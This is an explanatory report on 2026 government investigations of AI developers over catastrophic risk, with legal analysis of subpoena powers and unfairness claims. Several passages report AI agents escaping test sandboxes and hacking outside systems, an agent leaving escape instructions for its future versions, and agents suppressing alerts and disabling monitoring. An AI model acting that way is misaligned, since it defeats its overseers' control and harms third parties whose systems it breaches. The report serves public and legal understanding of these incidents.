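# Investigating AI developers over catastrophic risk: how officials weigh a speculative threat against near-term costs

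## Catastrophic risk, investigations and the choice officials face

A catastrophic-risk investigation of an AI developer is an official inquiry into whether the company's research could contribute to a future disaster. In 2026, US state attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices) and the European Commission all took steps toward such investigations, mostly under laws written for other problems.

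People who build the most advanced AI systems have warned that those systems could escape human control or help someone kill on a large scale, but no such disaster has occurred. A company that receives questions from the government, however, must immediately hire lawyers, take engineers off their work to collect documents, and explain itself to investors. Officials can measure these burdens fairly easily, while the benefit of asking depends on a disaster that may never happen. Delaying the decision doesn't make it easier, because only an actual disaster would settle the argument for good.

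### What the terms mean

In ordinary use a catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm from one incident. California has a statutory version. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, it is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing one of the following:

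- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The statute requires both the harm floor and one of the three behaviours, although the summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists them side by side, as if any one of them would be enough. The harm must also come from a single incident, so a chatbot that harmed ten thousand users one at a time would fall outside the definition, however bad the total. The suit that eight states brought in October 2026 over ChatGPT's effects on minors, which Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación* (2026) mentions alongside the FTC inquiry, therefore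 concerns a different kind of harm.

Fifty deaths is a low threshold compared with the warnings, since a single airliner crash can exceed it. Current and former OpenAI employees quoted in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, feared a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* cites a former Anthropic researcher who thinks AI could become clever enough to kill everyone. Because "catastrophic risk" can mean either a bad industrial accident or human extinction, an official needs to know which one a witness has in mind. Evidence that AI systems could cause a billion-dollar outage is at best weak evidence that they could cause human extinction. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) use a similarly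 low threshold in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, defining an AI catastrophe as one that causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They find this consistent with both SB 53 and the most severe tier in China's plan for natural disasters.

SB 53 sets no numerical threshold for "foreseeable and material". The Future of Privacy Forum contrasts this standard with the one in New York's RAISE Act before it was signed, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A one-in-a-hundred chance of killing thousands of people is arguably foreseeable and material, but it is not probable.

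A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's legislators defined a frontier model by computing power, as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. The legislators seem to have known that computing power is a rough proxy for capability, since a later clause, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the state's Department of Technology to reassess these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts such a training run, before it has sold anything. That timing matters because the incidents that drew officials' attention in 2026 took place largely in testing, on models the public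 could not yet use.

A speculative risk is a risk of a harm that has never occurred, so there are no past cases from which to estimate its frequency. Insurers can price house fires because houses burn every day, but they have no such record for an AI catastrophe, which Zhang and colleagues call unprecedented even as they urge governments to prepare for it. "Speculative" here describes the state of the evidence; the probability could still be high or negligible. Some speculative risks also have less evidence behind them than others. In its 2024 analysis of SB 1047, an earlier bill that never became law, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote of catastrophic harms from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". That risk lacked a known cause as well as a past case, whereas an official in late 2026 could at least ask about particular models.

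The feared disasters could happen in three main ways, all named in SB 53's findings. In the first, often called weapons uplift, a model gives a malicious person the knowledge to build a biological or chemical weapon that they could not have built alone. The second is a large cyberattack, in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) find unknown weaknesses in computer networks and exploit them faster than defenders can respond. The third is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot stop them. This can happen without a malicious human. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models adds a fourth category, harmful manipulation of people's behaviour, which plays little part in the inquiries of 2026.

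Loss of control is the most ambiguous of these terms because people use it at two scales. Zhang and colleagues mean an AI that evades its creators, acquires resources, copies itself and amasses power. Lawyers for the California Attorney General use the term for events during test runs, and allege that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times. As IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out, the company reported these cases itself, and they are not separately confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that leaves its test environment but halts when engineers cut the power meets only part of Zhang and colleagues' definition. Its escape may still be a precursor incident, a small event that shares some of the causes of a feared large one. It is hard to tell how much such incidents reveal about the large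 one, and counting them does not settle the question.

### Requesting, compelling, suing, restricting

A government can ask an AI developer for information, order it to hand information over, take it to court, or limit what it may build, test or release. Public debate and headlines easily confuse these four actions. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December 2026 that the European Commission was planning formal proceedings, while the Commission's spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still reading the replies. Both statements can be true, because the Commission could have been planning proceedings when it had only requested information.

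The least burdensome option for officials is to request information. In August 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in what the Pennsylvania Attorney General described as a demand for transparency (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The letter accused the company of posing "an imminent risk of substantial harm to our States" (City & State PA, 2026), but a letter of this sort carries no penalty for a poor answer. Officials need little more than a reason to be curious to send one, and if the worry turns out to be baseless, the company has lost some staff time. The weakness of a request is that the company chooses what to disclose.

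An investigative demand, such as a civil subpoena, takes that choice away. In October 2026 the FTC served demands on OpenAI and on Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the agency wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and content about privacy policies. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages, according to Infobae, and twelve days later the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Complying is expensive, and Anthropic told prospective shareholders that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Because a demand is legally binding, the official needs the legal power to issue it, and its subject must fall within that power. A company that thinks the official has overreached can challenge the demand in court.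 The official does not yet need proof of wrongdoing, since the purpose of the demand is to find out whether there was any.

When California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta went from investigating whether the company had broken the law to alleging that it had. He must now prove this to a judge while OpenAI's lawyers contest it. The company has more to lose than it did during the investigation. According to IBTimes UK, Bonta wants court orders, the return of money, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. The state also has more to lose, because a defeat would weaken its position, and that of other states, in the next case.

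A restriction does the most harm because it stops the activity itself, which hurts not only the company but also its customers and anyone else who would have benefited from the work. A court can order a mistaken fine repaid, but it cannot give back a year of research. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Public Citizen, an American consumer-advocacy group, and other nonprofits went much further in a separate suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, asking for a halt to further AI development, according to the Russian trade publication Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*. A judge would want a great deal of proof before granting that request, because it would take away a lawful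 business on the basis of a prediction.

The burden of proof rises with each step in this sequence because the company loses more and has a harder time getting it back. The official also has less control over the decision at later steps. An attorney general can send a letter on his own judgement but needs a judge to grant an injunction.

The order of these steps is not fixed. A broad subpoena can hurt a small firm more than a modest penalty would, and the nonprofits went to court without the power to issue a subpoena first. The answers obtained in one step also serve as evidence for the next. Bonta's office says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and cites this as one reason for going to court. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If Bonta is right, a company that discloses little can force an official to choose between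 stopping and escalating with less evidence than he wanted.

Whether the evidence for an AI catastrophe is strong enough to justify government action depends on the action. Someone can think the evidence is far too weak to justify a ban and still think it ample for a subpoena. The common objection that the evidence is too weak to justify action is therefore incomplete unless the speaker names the action.

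### Two ways to be wrong

An official can ignore a danger that is real, or pursue one that is empty.

If officials ignore a real danger, the harm falls mostly on people who have no dealings with the company, such as the patients of a hospital whose systems fail or the residents of a city where someone releases a pathogen. They did not accept the risk, and most have never heard of the model involved. If the harm is irreversible, no later investigation can repair it. Some harm may also occur without any disaster. Bonta's lawyers argue that governments, businesses and ordinary users should not have to pay to protect themselves against AI companies' unsafe experiments. Whatever they already spend on that protection is a present cost rather than a speculative one.

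If officials investigate a danger that turns out not to exist, the harm falls first on the company, its employees and its shareholders. If the inquiry slows useful work, patients and customers also lose something, though they will rarely know it. The agency loses hours it could have spent on harms with actual victims. California must also consider its treasury. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) puts AI-related venture capital in the state at $366 billion in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and says the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Those figures show how much the state has at stake in the industry, but no plausible subpoena would cost anything near that much. If officials question one company about a problem that all its rivals share, that company bears the burden alone. OpenAI made roughly this complaint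 about the California suit.

A pointless inquiry is also easier to notice than a neglected danger. The company under investigation has lawyers and a press office, and its expenses show up within months. The possible victims of a neglected danger cannot organise, because nobody knows who they are. In quiet years, this pushes officials towards inaction. After a frightening incident the pressure may well reverse, and an elected attorney general can gain from a suit whatever its merits. Later events do not reliably show whether the official made a mistake. If an inquiry ends and no disaster follows, the company can call it a waste and the official can call it a success, and the record will fit both claims. A fair judgement of the decision has to rest on what the official could have known at the time.

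An unnecessary letter wastes a few days, while an unnecessary halt could waste years. Stronger action does not reduce the risk of failing to prevent a real danger as predictably, because an inquiry protects nobody by itself. If an official opens one, collects documents that no one on the staff can interpret and closes the file, the danger remains.

The choice became pressing in 2026 because several developments came within months of each other. SB 53 took effect on 1 January. From July the leading developers disclosed that their agents had left test environments and broken into outsiders' computers, including those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. The Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports his warning that within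 six to twelve months AI could lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. OpenAI delayed its newest model over safety concerns that month. President Trump resisted a slowdown, and according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* he and the heads of the largest companies signed voluntary standards instead. The United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI, so officials had mainly subpoenas and general statutes on deception, unfair business practices and public nuisance to work with, and had to determine how far they could use them in response to these warnings.

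## The investigations opened so far and the reasons officials gave

In the American investigations of AI developers between 2023 and 2026, officials relied on laws against deception, unfair business practices, misuse of personal data and public nuisance. None of those laws requires proof of a catastrophe or the threat of one. Officials rarely mentioned catastrophe until July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Several then said they feared harm far more serious than a breach of consumer law.

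Catastrophic risk can be the legal ground for an inquiry or only officials' motive for opening it. The legal ground, which is the wrong that officials suspect, is usually easy to find because they have to state it in a complaint, but motives are harder to establish. Most state attorneys general face elections and speak to voters as well as judges, so a remark about hospitals and power grids at a press conference is weak evidence that fear for hospitals prompted the inquiry.

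| Began | Officials | Action | Law or subject | Part played by catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | FTC | Demand to OpenAI | Consumer protection, data security | None |
| January 2026 | California | Investigation of xAI's Grok | Sexual images made without consent | None |
| June 2026 | Florida | Suit against OpenAI; criminal inquiry | Deceptive practices, nuisance | None |
| 12 June 2026 | New York, Colorado and others | Subpoena to OpenAI | User data, minors, advertising | None |
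| Summer 2026 | FTC | Industry-wide inquiry; demands in October | Consumer protection | Possible motive |
| 4 August 2026 | Coalition of states | Letter to OpenAI | Consumer protection, data privacy | Motive |
| August 2026 | European Commission | Requests for information | EU AI Act | Possible legal ground |
| September 2026 | California | Investigation, subpoena and suit against OpenAI | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Motive, and part of the nuisance claim |
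| October 2026 | Eight states | Suits against OpenAI | Consumer protection | None |

### Harm that had already occurred

In July 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand about false statements ChatGPT had made about real people and a security lapse that had exposed some users' data. The FTC is a consumer-protection agency, and its demand asked about injuries consumers might have suffered. It did not ask about extinction, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed a public statement two months earlier that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

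The attorneys general of California and Delaware had wider powers over OpenAI because it began as a nonprofit, with a mission to build better-than-human AI safely, and needed their approval to restructure. Because that mission concerns safety, they could have asked about almost any danger in the company's research, but their September 2025 letter was about ChatGPT's users, according to The Independent's *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*. A young Californian had killed himself after long conversations with the chatbot, and there had been a murder-suicide in Connecticut. The two officials told OpenAI that its charitable mission obliged it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce this. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later cleared the restructuring in return for a binding agreement on security, which included an internal committee to review each model,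 according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter summary of Politico's reporting.

The inquiries of early 2026 also concerned people who had already come to harm. In January Bonta began investigating nonconsensual sexual images that people had made with Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. On 12 June a coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI for internal documents on its handling of user data, the safety of minors and its advertising. The Indian Express reports that New York and Colorado took part, and that the states were responding to public worries about self-harm among children, scams, lost jobs and data centres' energy use. OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and pointed to new parental controls.

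On the same Friday, the Trump administration cited national security in barring Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Mythos and Fable 5, its new and most powerful models. The states were meanwhile asking another developer for documents about advertising. Of the reasons American officials gave that year, national security is probably the closest to catastrophic risk, though the term covers anything from espionage to biological weapons. The order also suggests that the government can restrict a model without waiting for a public investigation when it can invoke national security.

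Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman in June. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleged that they put speed and profit ahead of users' safety, ignored experts' warnings, and sold a product that encourages self-harm and violence while assuring users that it was safe. Florida called the result a "dangerous public nuisance". California later applied the same theory to the testing of models rather than their sale. WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reports OpenAI's response that it had built protections for minors into its products, including a tool that estimates a user's age. Florida is conducting a separate criminal investigation.

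The eight states that sued in October made similar claims, alleging that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or others, the Associated Press reports. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving the model. In Canada, British Columbia has sued the company over a mass school shooting, alleging that it failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to Anews' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). These suits concern people who have already suffered, so a court can hear them without deciding whether AI might one day cause a disaster.

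### The Hugging Face attack changes the subject

On 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack, state attorneys general wrote to Altman on the letterhead of Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird. Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that they represented 15 states. Fox Business identifies them as Republicans in its headline, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*.

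The attorneys general suspected breaches of consumer-protection and data-privacy law. They faulted OpenAI for never confirming that its isolated test environment was in fact isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). According to Fox Business, they also cited reports of earlier warning signs: an agent had left instructions telling future versions of itself how to escape internal restrictions, monitoring systems had been offline during some tests, and employees had struggled to oversee several fast-moving evaluations at once. The attorneys general took all this from public reporting and technical findings, so at that stage they had little information that wasn't already public.

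The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records and protect employees who report misconduct. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General, they also asked it to stop the testing that led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe. The last request is unusual for a letter because it amounts to a restriction and puts the burden of proof on the company, whereas in court the state would normally bear that burden. Officials can ask for this much because the company is not compelled to comply with a letter. Fear of future harm was clearly a motive, since the attorneys general wrote of an imminent risk to their states, but they cited the same laws they would use against a careless retailer.

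The FTC's inquiry is harder to classify. The agency confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, and CBS News reports that the inquiry began over the summer. Ruberry (2026), in *FTC to investigate OpenAI, Anthropic for potential consumer harms*, calls it the first major American regulatory action after the agent incidents and the warnings about existential risk. But Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. If so, the attack cannot have prompted the inquiry, though it may have widened it.

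The October demands indicate the FTC's legal ground better than the timing does, because they covered security records as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. An investigator who suspects deception needs both kinds of document to compare what a company knew with what it told its customers. Privacy policies would be of little use in an investigation of extinction risk. Engadget, relaying an unnamed source, reports that the FTC is investigating possible consumer-protection violations and plans to send demands to other AI companies later. Myrow points out that such investigations can take years. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

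European officials come closest to having the legal power to investigate a developer over catastrophic risk. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include loss of control under the accompanying code of practice. The Commission can therefore ask how a developer guards against losing control of its models without first alleging that anyone misled a customer. It began sending requests for information in August 2026. If it opens the formal proceedings that Bloomberg reported in December, they will be the clearest test so far of whether an agency can investigate a developer over a disaster it might cause.

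Legislators are investigating too. US Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opened a probe of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in September. Australia, where an OpenAI agent got into a government health statistics portal in June, has a parliamentary inquiry. Lawmakers are freer than prosecutors to pursue a speculative risk because they can write new laws where existing ones don't fit.

In September a bipartisan coalition of attorneys general, including Bonta, wrote to Congress urging immediate regulation of large AI models and their developers. They cited the recent security incidents and insiders' warnings that the pace of development was becoming more dangerous. This is probably the clearest case in 2026 of American state officials giving catastrophic risk as their motive. They were asking for new law, so they may have doubted that existing statutes covered the danger, although officials who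 want more power have an obvious reason to call their present powers inadequate.

### California's case against OpenAI

Bonta opened a formal investigation of the attack in early September 2026. According to Shopifreaks, he said his office had been engaged with the incident since the start, and that he was watching whether the AI industry complied with state law on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. The list is long, so he had probably not yet decided which law OpenAI might have broken. At a conference that month, he called the matter a top priority and said his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

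At the end of September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena that covered the Hugging Face incident and other cybersecurity incidents and risks. In his office's statement, Bonta said that developers have "a moral and legal responsibility" to ensure that their models do not carry out or enable cyberattacks, whether in testing or after release. He acknowledged that the same models can help defend computer networks. He described a danger that had already materialised and did not mention extinction. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the company looked forward to providing information and had already strengthened its safeguards, notified the organisations affected and published its findings.

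Less than seven weeks later, on 16 November, Bonta sued. The 31-page complaint is mostly about management. His lawyers allege that OpenAI builds protections into the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them from the experimental models it trains and tests. The company had assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control in sandboxes, or sealed-off computing environments. The lawyers also allege that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had got out and were misusing other people's computers, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

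The lawyers argue that the attack was foreseeable, pointing out that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A developer's public warnings about dangerous AI can therefore become evidence of what it knew when it ran a risky test. The state also cites what OpenAI published during the investigation. In early October the company reported that agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it published research that found more capable models are harder to supervise.

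OpenAI was also the source of the complaint's best-known figure, more than 80 losses of control during testing. NPR notes that the company had disclosed fewer in public and that outside researchers had found fewer. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran, since 80 failures in a thousand runs would be far more alarming than 80 in ten million. The incidents also seem to vary in severity. OpenAI says it has not identified another as severe as Hugging Face, which the state disputes by citing the intrusion into the Australian health portal. Bonta's lawyers say the company refuses to give details of the full set, so nobody outside it can determine whether other incidents were as severe. Because the lawsuit uses a total that OpenAI itself counted and reported, rival developers may count their own failures less carefully.

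Bonta makes two claims. The first, under California's Unfair Competition Law, alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. He could win on that claim even if no AI system ever harmed anyone again. The second claim, public nuisance, is more about future harm. A public nuisance affects a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs its value to society. This argument is stronger the worse the potential harm is, so the state's lawyers raise the prospect of attacks on power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospitals and banks.

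The nuisance claim partly concerns catastrophic risk, since a successful attack on a power grid could easily exceed SB 53's billion-dollar threshold. But the state doesn't depend on that risk, because it can also cite intrusions that have already happened. Bonta brought neither claim directly under SB 53, although it is the state's own statute on catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody and apparently fell far short of the law's threshold.

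Bonta's motive is clearer than his legal basis. Myrow reports that the suit is partly an attempt to get ahead of future crises. In a statement quoted in Legal Reader's *California Files New Lawsuit Against OpenAI After Hugging Face Hack*, Bonta called the risk already unacceptable and said it would grow in scope and frequency without better safeguards. His lawyers also quoted the OpenAI employees who fear an irreversible loss of control.

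Yet Bonta dismisses rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies", a phrase his lawyers repeat in the complaint. This is hard to reconcile with the employees' warning, since an irreversible loss of control is more or less what people mean by rogue AI. He has a legal reason to separate the two. If the agents had misbehaved in a way nobody could have predicted, OpenAI could begin to build a defence, whereas a company that tests a dangerous product carelessly is responsible for the results. At his press conference, Bonta compared AI to a car or a toy, which nobody should build or test without proper safeguards. The comparison suits an ordinary safety case, but it would help him less if he later wanted exceptional restrictions on research, because a badly tested toy does not threaten an irreversible disaster.

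The suit is probably not mainly about money. At $2,500 per violation for each defendant, 80 violations would cost OpenAI's two legal entities a total of $400,000, although a court might count violations differently, for example by the number of customers misled. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the case could lead a judge to order better monitoring of agents, and that discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Discovery might give Bonta the records he says his subpoenas failed to obtain, but the public might never see them if the parties settle before trial. When IBTimes UK reported on the filing, no court had ruled on either claim.

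### OpenAI's reply that California singled it out

Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He denied that the company had stonewalled, saying it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and would continue to engage constructively.

He is right that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their AI systems hacked into places they should not have. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits sued five developers together. They attribute to Anthropic's models a false report to the Philadelphia police and access to Georgia's vote-count data behind a paywall. Bonta had said in September that he was examining Anthropic, but in November he sued only OpenAI.

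This most weakens his claim that the attack resulted from an internal culture at OpenAI that puts growth ahead of safety. If companies with different managers and cultures have had similar failures, OpenAI's culture cannot be the whole explanation, and a court order that reforms one company will leave much of the danger in place. But OpenAI cannot answer a charge of deception by pointing out that competitors have the same technical problem. If it told customers that its test environments were secure when it had reason to doubt this, it misled them regardless of what Anthropic was doing.

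Pusateri's argument may also work against OpenAI, because a hazard common to every leading developer gives officials more reason to investigate and favours an inquiry across the whole industry, like the FTC's. His reply is strongest as a complaint about fairness. Bonta can say that he had to start somewhere, that the largest known attack came from OpenAI, and that OpenAI answered his subpoenas poorly, though the company disputes this last point and the public has not seen the exchange.

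### Officials who prefer voluntary controls

In 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety. Bonta's office says it has opposed three federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI. Meanwhile, California Governor Gavin Newsom has signed two bills to strengthen safeguards and ordered research into a "kill switch" for agents that escape control, according to CBS News.

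Trump has instead asked the companies for promises. In June 2026 he signed an order inviting them to let the government oversee new models before release. On 29 September he met the industry's leaders at the White House to sign an accord on "super intelligence", the term he prefers to artificial intelligence. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for SpaceX and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. They committed to "robust internal controls", but the accord is voluntary, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

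There is a reasonable case for this approach, because developers understand their systems better than any agency does and can change a testing procedure within days, while a lawsuit takes years. OpenAI published technical and independent reports on the Hugging Face attack, strengthened its safeguards and wrote a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions before any judge ordered it to. But if Bonta's allegations are true, OpenAI had also promised strict controls before July and did not keep that promise. The accord gives outsiders no obvious way to check whether a company is keeping its promises, whereas investigators can use a subpoena to find out.

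Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, make a different argument against holding AI back. In an essay quoted by the Los Angeles Times, they write that society becomes safer when many people have access to AI and can develop ways to withstand disruptions. They, too, compare AI to cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws without anyone having to stop driving. The argument has some force for products already in public use. It applies poorly to Hugging Face, where the agents ran on experimental models that were not available to the public, so outsiders could not learn about those models and prepare.

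The federal government has sometimes, but not always, preferred promises to investigations. The FTC confirmed its inquiry one day after the White House ceremony. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the president's AI task force, which Engadget describes as more concerned with American leadership of the industry than with regulation. Ferguson leads the widest American investigation while working with a White House that opposes a slowdown, but so far this has not stopped him from demanding the companies' records.

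## How much suspicion the law requires before an investigation

An American agency can demand a company's records without evidence that the company has harmed anyone or broken any law. It would need that evidence only to win a case later, so a demand alone is a weak sign that a case will follow.

### Why an agency may ask without proof

The leading case is *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The FTC had ordered the Morton Salt Company and other salt producers to stop certain trade practices. A federal appeals court backed the order and told the companies to report on their compliance within 90 days, which they did. The FTC then ordered further reports, on its own authority, to check that they were still complying. The companies resisted and won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court ruled for the FTC.

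Earlier judges had been suspicious of such demands. In 1924 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let the FTC search through tobacco companies' letters in the hope of finding evidence of wrongdoing, and lawyers summed up the rule as "no fishing expeditions". Justice Robert Jackson, writing for the Court in the salt case, called that slogan "colorful and nostalgic". He thought a judge needs a dispute to settle before summoning evidence, but an agency that enforces a law is more like a grand jury, which may investigate on mere suspicion or to satisfy itself that nobody is breaking the law. Even "official curiosity" could be enough to justify an agency's demand for information.

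Jackson also made the practical point that the people who hold the information are usually the ones who least want to hand it over. An agency that had to prove a violation before seeing any records would catch only the violations that are visible from outside. AI testing is a strong example of activity that outsiders can't see, because it happens on a company's own computers.

Under *Morton Salt*, an agency's demand for information is lawful if the agency has authority over the subject, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant to the inquiry. The size or probability of the suspected harm is not part of the test. An official who fears a catastrophe therefore doesn't have to show that it is likely, but must still connect the questions to a law that the agency enforces.

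A developer would probably fail if it argued that its case was different from Morton Salt's. Morton Salt was already under a court decree, so the FTC had more reason to check on it than on a company with a clean record, and Jackson raised "official curiosity" only as a hypothetical. But in *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), which Jackson relied on, the Supreme Court had already allowed investigators to demand records from newspaper publishers just to find out whether they were obeying wage law. California's Supreme Court adopted much the same test for state agencies in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), so state investigators there don't need much more suspicion than federal ones.

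### The FTC's powers and how a company can resist

The FTC can order a company to write a report, or it can issue a civil investigative demand. The power to order reports, under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, is the broader of the two. It covers a company's organisation, business, conduct, practices and management, and the FTC can use it without suspecting a violation. In September 2025 the agency used it to ask seven companies, including OpenAI, how they assessed the safety of companion chatbots for children. The FTC (2025) also cites, in a summary of its powers, a general authority to "prosecute any inquiry necessary to its duties".

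Section 20 governs civil investigative demands, which must concern a possible violation. The statute's definition of a violation, reproduced by Counsel Stack, covers unfair or deceptive practices and breaches of antitrust law. The FTC must have reason to believe the recipient may hold relevant material, which is much easier to show than reason to believe the recipient broke the law. It must also state in the demand what conduct it is investigating and which law applies.

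Reports under section 6(b) are therefore probably the FTC's best way to study catastrophic risk itself. The agency could ask every frontier developer how it isolates its test environments without suspecting any of them of misleading a customer. It could investigate "the risk of human extinction" under section 20 only if it first tied that risk to deception, unfairness or competition. However, it could easily use section 20 to demand the same safety records while investigating whether a company's promises about safety were true.

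A company that wants to fight a demand must first take its objections to the FTC. The FTC adopted a proposal, described in Federal Register's *Rules of Practice* (2012), that requires companies to meet its staff and try to narrow a demand before filing a formal challenge. The company has 20 days from receiving the demand to file a petition, which must contain all its objections in no more than 5,000 words, according to the version of the rule in LegalFix's *Petitions to limit or quash Commission compulsory process*. The commissioners who issued the demand also decide the petition.

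If the FTC refuses to narrow or withdraw a section 20 demand, the company can still decline to comply. The FTC cannot fine the company for this and must ask a federal judge to enforce the demand. There the company can argue that the demand fails the *Morton Salt* test. Its chances are worse if it skipped the earlier steps, since Jackson held that judges may expect a company to have sought reasonable terms from the agency first. The salt producers had never asked the FTC to narrow its order. They had argued that the agency had no power to issue one, which left them with little evidence that the order was too burdensome.

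Most disputes end in negotiation over dates, search terms and which employees' files to search. Section 6(f) of the FTC Act, in the text published by GovInfo, bars the FTC from publishing a developer's trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but lets the agency share them with federal and state law enforcement under certain conditions. The limit on publication matters for AI because a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help someone repeat the escape.

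### What the FTC must prove to win

The FTC needs far more evidence to win a case than to open an inquiry. Its main legal theories against an AI developer would be deception and unfairness. To prove deception, it must show that the company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. It doesn't have to show that anyone was injured, so a false claim about the security of test environments could be enough.

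Unfairness is harder to prove. Section 5(n), which Congress added to the FTC Act in 1994, lets the agency call a practice unfair only if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers" (quoted in full in *Civil Government Enforcement*, a chapter in a handbook of antitrust law). Consumers must also be unable to reasonably avoid the injury, and the practice's benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. Catastrophic risk meets some of these conditions much more easily than others.

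**Substantial injury.** An AI disaster that killed thousands would be a substantial injury, but none has happened. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, on which Congress later based section 5(n), the FTC said it was not concerned with "trivial or merely speculative" harms, but in a footnote it counted "a significant risk of concrete harm" as substantial. An official would therefore have to show that an AI catastrophe was a significant risk rather than a speculative harm, and the statement sets no probability threshold between the two.

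Congress clearly meant the phrase "causes or is likely to cause" to cover some harms that have not yet occurred, since "causes" alone would cover only those that have. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted this reading in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a case about a hotel group's weak computer security, although hackers had already stolen customers' card details by then. Judges have disagreed about how probable a harm must be to count as "likely".

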